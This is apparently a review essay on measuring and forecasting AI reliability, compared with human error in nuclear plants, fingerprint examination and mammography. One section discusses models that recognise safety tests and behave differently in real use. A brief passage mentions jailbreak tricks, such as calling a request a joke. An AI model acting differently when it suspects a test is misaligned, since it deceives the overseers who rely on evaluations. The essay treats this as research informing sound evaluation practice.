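A task that takes a person a third of a second is too short to give an agent, and such figures come from extending a curve far beyond the results it was fitted to. The two lower curves differ even more when each is fitted freely to all the data, and Ord reports a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord considers the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

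In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three also gives 300 tasks for a 1% failure rate, and it gives 3,000 for a 99.9% horizon. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

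METR expects the horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent evidence. The curve also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* fitted a curve that could level off below 100%, and it levelled off at 70% when METR's set of very short tasks was excluded. The commenter had a language model draw the graph and did little checking, but the result suggests that the top of the curve depends heavily on those tasks.

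### Random and repeatable errors

When an agent fails a long task, trying again helps only if the failure was partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random, and whether that share grows with longer reasoning and larger models. They split error into bias, the tendency to produce the same wrong result, and variance, the scatter between runs:

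error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

If an agent's code passes a certain test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. An agent that always fails the test scores 0, and one that fails it in a tenth of its runs scores 0.9. A very reliable agent can therefore have a high score.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

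Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the team also compared shorter and longer runs of the same question or repair. The longer runs had similar accuracy but substantially higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may have nothing to do with the model, because a long argument can support several answers to a question while a short one may make only one plausible. That would undermine conclusions about how models reason, but it matters less to an operator, who can expect failures in longer runs to be less repeatable either way.

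The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance.

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. RobertM also criticises the paper for drawing conclusions about future superintelligent systems from a ratio that leaves out the size of the errors. A member of the paper's team agreed in a reply that some of the writing overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

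Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Agents can rarely use this method on a whole task because they cannot undo the effects of one attempt before starting the next.

Allowing models more reasoning also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspected that the models were using the extra reasoning to backtrack and correct themselves. They checked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions, and more frequent use went with more random errors on the general-knowledge questions.

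## Studies of whether failures can be foreseen

A failure that recurs on every run does less damage if someone knows in advance which tasks cause it. The prediction may come from a user deciding which tasks to give the model, the model itself, a separate program trained on the model's past results, or testers estimating before release how often a rare failure will occur.

### What users expect

People usually expect a system that solves hard problems to solve easy ones too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by asking participants to estimate how many people would get it wrong.

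The models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, so human judgement was of some use in predicting failures. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. A user who had seen a model add 50-digit numbers could still get a wrong sum from it for 3913 and 92.

Newer models also gave wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer. The paper treats this as a loss of reliability, although the older models often "avoided" a question only by producing text that did not address it, which does not show caution. Human checking did not make up for the errors, because participants often accepted wrong answers as right. Easy additions and many of the anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the checkers rarely made mistakes. Most participants were not experts, and the models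 had neither tools nor the long reasoning that later models use.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate. A wrong answer changed people's expectations more often than a right one. Some participants saw Llama-2 70B correctly work out one footballer's position after a series of swaps and became more confident that it could do the same for a teammate, but it got the teammate's position wrong.

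From about 19,000 such judgements, the researchers trained a small model to imitate how people revise their expectations. They used it to simulate users who give a language model a question only when they are confident enough that it will answer correctly. GPT-4 scored best of eight models for users who require 50% confidence but worst for those who require 99%, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. That gap is small and comes from simulated users and 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. It suggests, however, that GPT-4's greater accuracy gave very cautious users no advantage.

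Using a system for longer does not necessarily correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent that was good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary study chose the right one of two options only 47% of the time, so participants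 could rarely check the advice themselves. Users who ask a model about unfamiliar law or medicine often have the same difficulty.

### Whether easy tasks are safe now

Errors on easy tasks have become much rarer since GPT-4 but have not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four closely related tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. With four attempts at each task, they got all 16 attempts in a group right only 85.8% of the time on average.

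The failures cluster in certain groups of tasks, which should make them easier to forecast. A model with a 97% success rate gets through all 16 attempts much more often than the 61% of the time expected if failures were random (0.97¹⁶). Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The results overstate how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. Some tasks were also harder than they look, since people averaged 90.8% on the original task in each group.

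Faulty tests can also make models look less reliable than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined older benchmarks and found that, on most of them, wrong labels or bad questions caused most of the recorded errors. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every corrected benchmark.

How well human difficulty predicts a model's failures depends on the task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved nine. People and models agree more on written reasoning, where *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy across 160 questions. On code deliberately made hard to read, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026)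 found correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and almost none for other types of model.

Expert ratings can sometimes predict a model's accuracy better than the model's own ratings. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings of the same questions did not track their accuracy.

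### What a model's confidence can do

A model's confidence is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The table compares this model with an equally accurate one over 100 questions.

| Model | Reported confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
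|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Varying | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Varying | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. If an operator tells them not to answer when their confidence is below 50%, the varying model gives 50 answers, of which five are wrong, and withholds 15 answers that would have been right. The constant model answers every question and makes 40 mistakes.

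Discrimination is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the model gives the right answer higher confidence, with ties counted as half. It is 0.50 for the constant model, the same as chance, and 0.81 for the varying one. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the operator would have to discard 52% of its right answers. With a discrimination of 0.85, the operator would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only when discrimination is above 0.95.

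They conclude that models should express doubt in their wording instead of staying silent. A model would sound confident only when it would probably give the same answer if asked again. This keeps right answers available and warns the user about answers that might change, but it doesn't warn about a mistake the model makes every time.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, then any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than leaving a blank. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose chance of being right is p then gains on average by answering only if

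p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should be more than 90% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding separate tests of hallucination (confident false statements) would leave the existing incentive to guess in place.

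The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a factual benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. When it launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, on the harder current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

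Most of that score reflects knowledge. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 implies about 12% wrong answers. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered more than half incorrectly instead of abstaining. That share was 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Abstaining evidently does not require a large model, but a low share alone proves little, since a model that refused every question would have a share of zero.

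Models also answer questions that have no right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-4o chose it in 38% of cases and the newer GPT-5 in 19%, although GPT-5 was less confident on average. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a test of when agents should stop acting. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and skill at tasks was only weakly related to skill at abstaining.

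### Agents forecasting their own success

Forecasting an agent's success is harder than forecasting the success of one answer because the forecast covers a whole series of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate copies of the same models estimated the chance of success, some from the task alone and others after reading the finished code.

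| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell success from failure and may have made them slightly worse at it, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made the models more confident. In one task, an agent had to handle a new display setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the model forecast a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the agent would not know an exact name used by the browser. After seeing the code, the model raised its forecast to 82%, but the code failed.

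Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad code, so it became no better at ranking good code above bad. A simple formula that rescaled the original forecasts to match past results calibrated them far better than the new instructions did. This rescaling can correct the average forecast, but it cannot help an operator choose which code to inspect.

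Models are also commonly overconfident before they start a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), all the models tested overestimated their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, though most did better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on computer tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

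Results vary by model and by the kind of judgement. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models that act in physical surroundings to assess their own progress, and their discrimination scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. The models were worse at judging whether the last step had changed anything than at judging how far they had got. This fits the Princeton finding that most agents could not identify their own failures.

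Training can improve these forecasts to a limited extent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent learned to predict earlier in a run which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An operator could use such forecasts to avoid giving the agent unsuitable tasks, but failures that depend on chance would remain.

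### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. For example, a model might assign customer complaints to ten departments by giving each department a probability. The operator takes 500 past complaints for which the right department is known. For each complaint, the operator records 1 minus the probability the model gave the right department, as a measure of the model's error.

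The operator then arranges the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of past cases, α is the error rate the operator will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 cases and a 10% error rate, k is 451. If the 451st score is 0.8, then for each new complaint the operator keeps every department with a probability of at least 0.2. A new complaint's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 positions among the old scores, so the chance that the set includes the right department is at least 451/501, or just over 90%.

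The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A model that is poor at telling departments apart will produce long lists of them, which are safe but not very helpful. Free text has no short list of possible answers, so variants of the method remove doubtful statements or have the model abstain instead.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If nine-tenths of complaints are ordinary, and the method is right on 99% of those but only 9% of the unusual ones, it is still right on 90% overall. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A new product line, a model update or a customer trying to trick the system breaks that assumption, and the calculation does not detect this.

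Like the 3/n bound, conformal prediction requires many past cases when the target is strict. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs at least 9,999 past cases, because with fewer the method has to list every department.

### Predictors trained on a model's record

Developers can collect a model's results on many tasks and train a separate program to predict its success on new ones. These predictions may be more accurate than the model's own. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, calls these programs assessors.

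Assessors are central to a research programme that José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call Predictable AI. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a framework in which a forecaster can use the whole history of a system's use, including the tasks, users and outputs, and whether each output was valid. The user matters because the same model may succeed for someone who writes detailed instructions and fail for someone who writes a few words. A forecaster could learn this difference from the history but not from the current request alone.

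Other predictors use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, on activations from before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be right. The probes worked on mathematics and programming questions. The difficulty they detected differed from human ratings and changed with how the model generated answers. The researchers matched the accuracy of an expensive set-up at 70% lower cost by sending each question to the model most likely to solve it.

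Such signals may be weaker for factual questions, perhaps because a false date may look just like a true one, whereas a mathematics problem can look hard before anyone attempts it. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which probes for truthfulness did poorly on new kinds of question, and conjecture that the network often holds no information that would separate its errors from its knowledge.

An assessor also has to learn from tasks very close to those it will assess. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, so good results on one task were a poor guide to results on another. Because an assessor learns one model's pattern of failures, the developer also has to recheck the assessor after every update to the model.

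### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. After 10,000 queries without a dangerous output, the 3/n bound still allows a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 dangerous outputs in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to learn more from the same tests.

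Testers can estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears. If the behaviour is producing one exact piece of text, for example, they can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, and nearly all the risk comes from a few with unusually high values. The largest value found increases as testers try more queries, following a regular pattern that they can extend to larger numbers of queries.

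In a simplified illustration, the highest probability that any single query produces a given behaviour is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest probability will reach 10⁻³ among 10 million queries, and a user who repeats the worst query 1,000 times will probably see the behaviour. The researchers report successful forecasts of behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

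Small errors in the trend grow quickly when it is extended this far. If the largest value in the illustration really rose 16-fold with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for 10 million would be about four times too low. The range is also limited, since a developer who expects a billion queries would have to test a million to stay within a factor of a thousand. The forecast applies only to queries like those tested, so it may not hold for attackers who search for the worst wording. Testers also have to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast failures that nobody has thought of.

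### When models recognise tests

Every forecast from test results assumes that the model will behave the same way in use. Developers and outside testers have reported models that write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. The clues can be as simple as an invented company name, an unusually tidy set of files or, as in the Princeton experiments, a file path containing the name of a well-known benchmark. Counting the times models mention being tested gives only a rough idea of how often they recognize a test, because a model may respond to a clue without mentioning it.

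Recognising that a scenario is artificial matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. The model may follow rules more carefully when the scenario resembles its safety training, or take more risks if it treats the scenario as an exercise in which nothing is real. It could do either without planning to deceive anyone, since training on many artificial tasks could teach it to handle them differently from real ones.

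Suppose a model recognises 90% of safety tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the time in unrecognised tests and in real use. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, while users would experience 1%. Running a thousand times as many tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%. A conformal guarantee or an assessor built on those tests would have the same error. Developers can look for such a gap by replaying real requests, with personal details removed, and comparing the results with those from artificial tests.

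## Studies of human error and comparisons with AI

People also misread instructions, skip checks and give different answers on different days. Nuclear engineers have had to quantify such errors because operators are part of a plant's defences. Human error rates could provide another standard for AI, under which a system is reliable enough if it fails no more often than the people who did the work before.

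### How engineers estimate human error

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. The analyst divides a job into steps and gives each one a human error probability. If every step has to succeed, as Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) explain in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, the probability of failing the whole job is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

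The same calculation applies to an agent on a long task, except that here each step has its own error rate.

SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, divides tasks into two types. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and its starting error rate is 1 in 100. Action means carrying out the decision, and its starting error rate is 1 in 1,000, based on error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The analyst then applies multipliers to these rates to reflect the conditions. Boring and Blackman list eight conditions, most with separate multipliers for normal, degraded and severely degraded performance. The table gives some of the multipliers.

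| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| Little training | × 10 | × 3 |
| Thorough training | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Missing or misleading instruments | × 50 | × 50 |

Suppose a tube bursts in one of a reactor's three steam generators, and the crew has to work out which one and isolate it. An analyst who sees high stress as the only problem gets 0.02 for the diagnosis and 0.002 for the action, a total of about 2%. Another analyst also rates the instruments as misleading for the diagnosis (× 50) and the situation as moderately complex (× 2). Multiplying everything gives 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

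p = p₀M / [p₀(M − 1) + 1]

Here p₀ is the starting value and M is the product of the multipliers. Two extra ratings have raised the estimate about thirtyfold, to 67%.

The analyst must also judge how much one error makes the next more likely. Suppose a colleague checking the work would miss an error 1% of the time if the two people's errors were independent. THERP, an older and widely used method, raises this to 6% for low dependence, 15% for moderate and about 50% for high. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these adjustments had no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

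### How well the estimates match simulator results

The NRC's International HRA Empirical Study compared estimates of human error with the performance of real operators. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at set tasks in a nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews then worked through simulated accidents without knowing the scenarios in advance, and the researchers who judged their performance did not know the predictions.

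When a steam generator tube burst and the instruments worked, all 14 crews identified and isolated the right generator. When some radiation readings also failed, seven of the 14 crews did not do this in the required way. Every crew failed the hardest task, although one team of analysts had put the probability of failure at 2.5%.

The analysts disagreed widely. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, their estimates differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about a factor of 10 in scenarios where the plant lost its feedwater. Many estimates were too low for the hardest tasks, partly because some analysts assumed a crew following written procedures would have little left to diagnose. Taken together, however, the estimates ranked the harder tasks roughly correctly.

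The Halden study could not test the low failure probabilities that matter most in a well-run plant. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 1 in 10,000 to 13%. A US follow-up, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), had several teams apply each method, so it could separate weaknesses in the methods from differences between analysts. Its overall findings largely agreed with those from Halden.

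Analysts now have more data. One Korean table of simulator results has 45,000 rows, and the NRC has a newer method that draws on operator training records. But trained operators rarely make errors, and conditions vary. Kim and colleagues report that the American database allows between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of task, so analysts have to pool results from situations that are similar but not identical. Human error rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 are therefore useful as rough magnitudes, but not as measured constants that an AI system could be held to.

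### How often experts contradict themselves

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. They divide it into three parts. Level noise arises when one judge is harsher than another on average. Pattern noise arises when judges rank cases differently, for example because one is harder on repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. If each part is measured as a standard deviation, then

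total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Occasion noise is the human counterpart of the variation between an agent's runs. To isolate it, researchers have to give the same person the same case twice. The best-known figures on sentencing combine it with the other two kinds of noise. In a study of 208 US federal judges, the average sentence was seven years, and Sibony and Sunstein report that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

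In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, giving each one 25 pairs of prints from the earlier test without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

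Examiners also had to decide whether a print was good enough to identify anyone, and here they agreed with their earlier answer 89.7% of the time. This yes-or-no decision allows a rough comparison with AI agents. If someone says yes with probability p on each occasion, two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = [1 + (2p − 1)²] / 2

The Princeton team's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)², so the examiners' 89.7% agreement corresponds to a score of 0.79. The agents in that study scored between 0.55 and 0.87, or about 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for having only five runs. The examiners would rank near the top of that range. But the tasks have little in common, and the researchers chose challenging fingerprints. The comparison therefore shows only that expert judgment can vary about as much as a fairly consistent agent's results.

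Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms "noise-free" because the same input should give the same output. This is true of a fixed formula but usually not of a language model, which can respond differently to the same input on different occasions (occasion noise). But two copies of one model share the same network, so they have no lasting differences in severity or pattern. Replacing a hundred judges with one model would remove such differences between judges, but any bias in the model would affect every case.

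### Comparing AI with radiologists

A fair comparison between AI and people uses the same cases under the same conditions and includes people's usual checks. Breast screening comes closer to this than most fields. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes the German system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases. This system still misses many cancers; *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) cites German detection rates of 70% to 72%.

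The choice of cases can change the result of a comparison. *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists in specially arranged reading tests, with an average AUC (the chance of ranking a mammogram with cancer above one without) of 0.87 compared with 0.81. When the comparison used radiologists' original readings of women screened one after another, the two performed similarly. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) also found similar performance when the AI was set to clear the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist, with the AI finding 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist 68.6%.

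The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of mammography screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

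| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant, but extra diagnoses may explain part of it. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Detecting such cancers raises the share found at screening without reducing the number that surface before the next screening.

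Interval cancers are therefore a cleaner measure of harmful misses, but the evidence on them is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. The trial supports the claim that AI-assisted screening is about as good as double reading on this measure, and possibly better.

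The human error rate, like an agent's, depends on the definition of failure. In the control group, screening did not find 26% of the cancers. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of such interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. If only those count as human errors, the rate would be 5% to 8% of all the cancers, or 19 to 28 women.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test AI working alone. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Reading images is also a narrow task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes such work from open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor must combine scattered information into a list of possible causes and a plan. Language models are mostly used for open-ended work,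 so a good result in mammography is weak evidence of how well they perform.

### Whether AI makes different kinds of mistake

Two systems with equal error rates can carry different risks if one makes mistakes that nobody is looking for. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors usually occur at the edge of a person's knowledge. These errors come in clusters, so someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail others. They also get worse with tiredness, and people often admit when they don't know something. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects and state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

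Later evidence supports only part of this. Models' errors do cluster, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed, though not always where people would expect. Models' confidence is somewhat informative about whether their answers to factual questions are correct, but much less informative when agents judge their own finished work.

Human experts fit the description less well than Schneier and Sanders suggest. The fingerprint examiners could always answer "inconclusive", yet 85% of them wrongly ruled out at least one true match. Their rare false matches looked random. No two examiners made the same one in the original test, and examiners repeated none of the four that the researchers retested. By contrast, they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions and often made them on the same prints as their colleagues. A second examiner is therefore a better safeguard against false matches than against wrong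 exclusions.

Schneier and Sanders give counter-examples of their own. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but pollsters see the same effect in people. Some tricks that make models break their rules, such as claiming a request is a joke, also work on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not.

Mammography allows a direct comparison of AI and human errors, because AI and radiologists have read the same images. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its highest risk score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 40% of the interval cancers and about 9% of the examinations without cancer. It could therefore have flagged many cancers that two radiologists missed, but it had far more difficulty with those than with the ones they found. Some of these shared misses are unavoidable, since some interval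 cancers are not visible at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that a newer version of one AI system gave the top score to 93.5% of radiologist-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but that the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

Whether a difference between human and AI errors matters depends on how the existing checks work. Hospital staff count surgical instruments after an operation, which reveals a missing clamp no matter who left it behind. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes after a long time at one task, but rotation would not help with software that does not tire. A manager who recognizes careless employees by a few obvious mistakes may overlook a model's errors because the work containing them is fluent and tidy.

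HRA would need similar changes before anyone could apply it to AI. Conditions such as unfamiliar wording or faulty tools would replace stress and fatigue. For example, if rephrasing lowers an agent's accuracy from 75% to 63%, its failure rate rises from 25% to 37%, a multiplier of about 1.5. These multipliers would be easier to measure for agents than for reactor crews, since testers can run thousands of trials. But a new model could make a table of multipliers obsolete within months, whereas human abilities change little from one decade to the next.

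### People as checkers of AI

Many organisations plan to catch AI errors by having a person review the output. If an agent makes a harmful error on 1 task in 100 and the operator can accept at most 1 in 10,000, the reviewer has to catch 99% of the errors. A reviewer who catches half of them reduces the rate to only 1 in 200.

People often give too much weight to a machine's suggestions and so catch far fewer errors than they would working alone. Researchers call this automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 45%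 of the time.

The reactor crews at Halden had a similar problem with ordinary instruments. In one scenario the plant lost its feedwater, and the crews had to start emergency cooling once the water in two of the three steam generators fell below a set level. Two of the three level gauges were faulty and would never show a level that low. Of the ten crews with usable results, seven did not start the cooling before the generators ran dry, two started it for a different reason, and one started it because it had recognised the false readings.

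The crews had fewer people than usual and were busy with a procedure for restoring the feedwater, so carelessness does not explain their error. They had trained for faulty gauges, but not during this kind of accident. A person supervising an AI agent is likely to face the same combination of a plausible display, a competing task and a failure that no one has rehearsed. All seven crews started the cooling later, before the simulated reactor core would have been damaged. They recovered because they got new information from the plant and had enough time to use it, which a reviewer approving an instant payment does not have.

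Automation bias does not always cancel out the benefit of AI. The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the AI's markings, so the results already include any tendency to follow them too readily, and overall the results were at least as good as double reading. Poor advice is most dangerous when the user can't check it, as in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, where an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people about half the time.

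Having people judge a case before they see the AI's result can also reduce the bias. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI raised a concern, the case could go to a consensus conference. This keeps the first human readings independent of the AI, but saves less labour than having the AI decide how many people read each mammogram.

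### Whether matching people is enough

The case for using human performance as the standard is strongest when people already do the job and their mistakes cause serious harm. If an AI system would miss fewer cancers than current practice, rejecting it because it cannot achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave more women undiagnosed. Many people likewise judge driverless cars against the crash rates of human drivers.

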